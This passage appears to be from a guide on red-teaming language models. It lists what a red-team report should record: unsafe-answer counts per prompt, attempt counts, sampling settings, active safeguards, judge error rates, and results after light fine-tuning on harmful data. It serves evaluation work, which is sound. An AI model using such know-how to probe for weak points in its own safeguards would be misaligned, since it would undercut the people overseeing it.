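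### What a report should contain

A red-team report should let readers estimate the risk from a persistent attacker and see what kind of repair the model needs. It should include:

- the number of unsafe answers to each prompt, since an average can't distinguish Model A from Model B
- the number of attempts per prompt, whether the attacker could adapt between them, and whether the rate counts attempts or prompts
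- the temperature, the top-p or top-k setting, any standing instructions, and which safeguards were running
- how often the judge wrongly labels safe answers unsafe and unsafe answers safe, according to people who checked a sample
- how often the model recognises the harm in prompts it failed on, with its false alarms on matching harmless prompts
- the results after light fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data, since prompts alone can miss the audit gap between models that look equally safe
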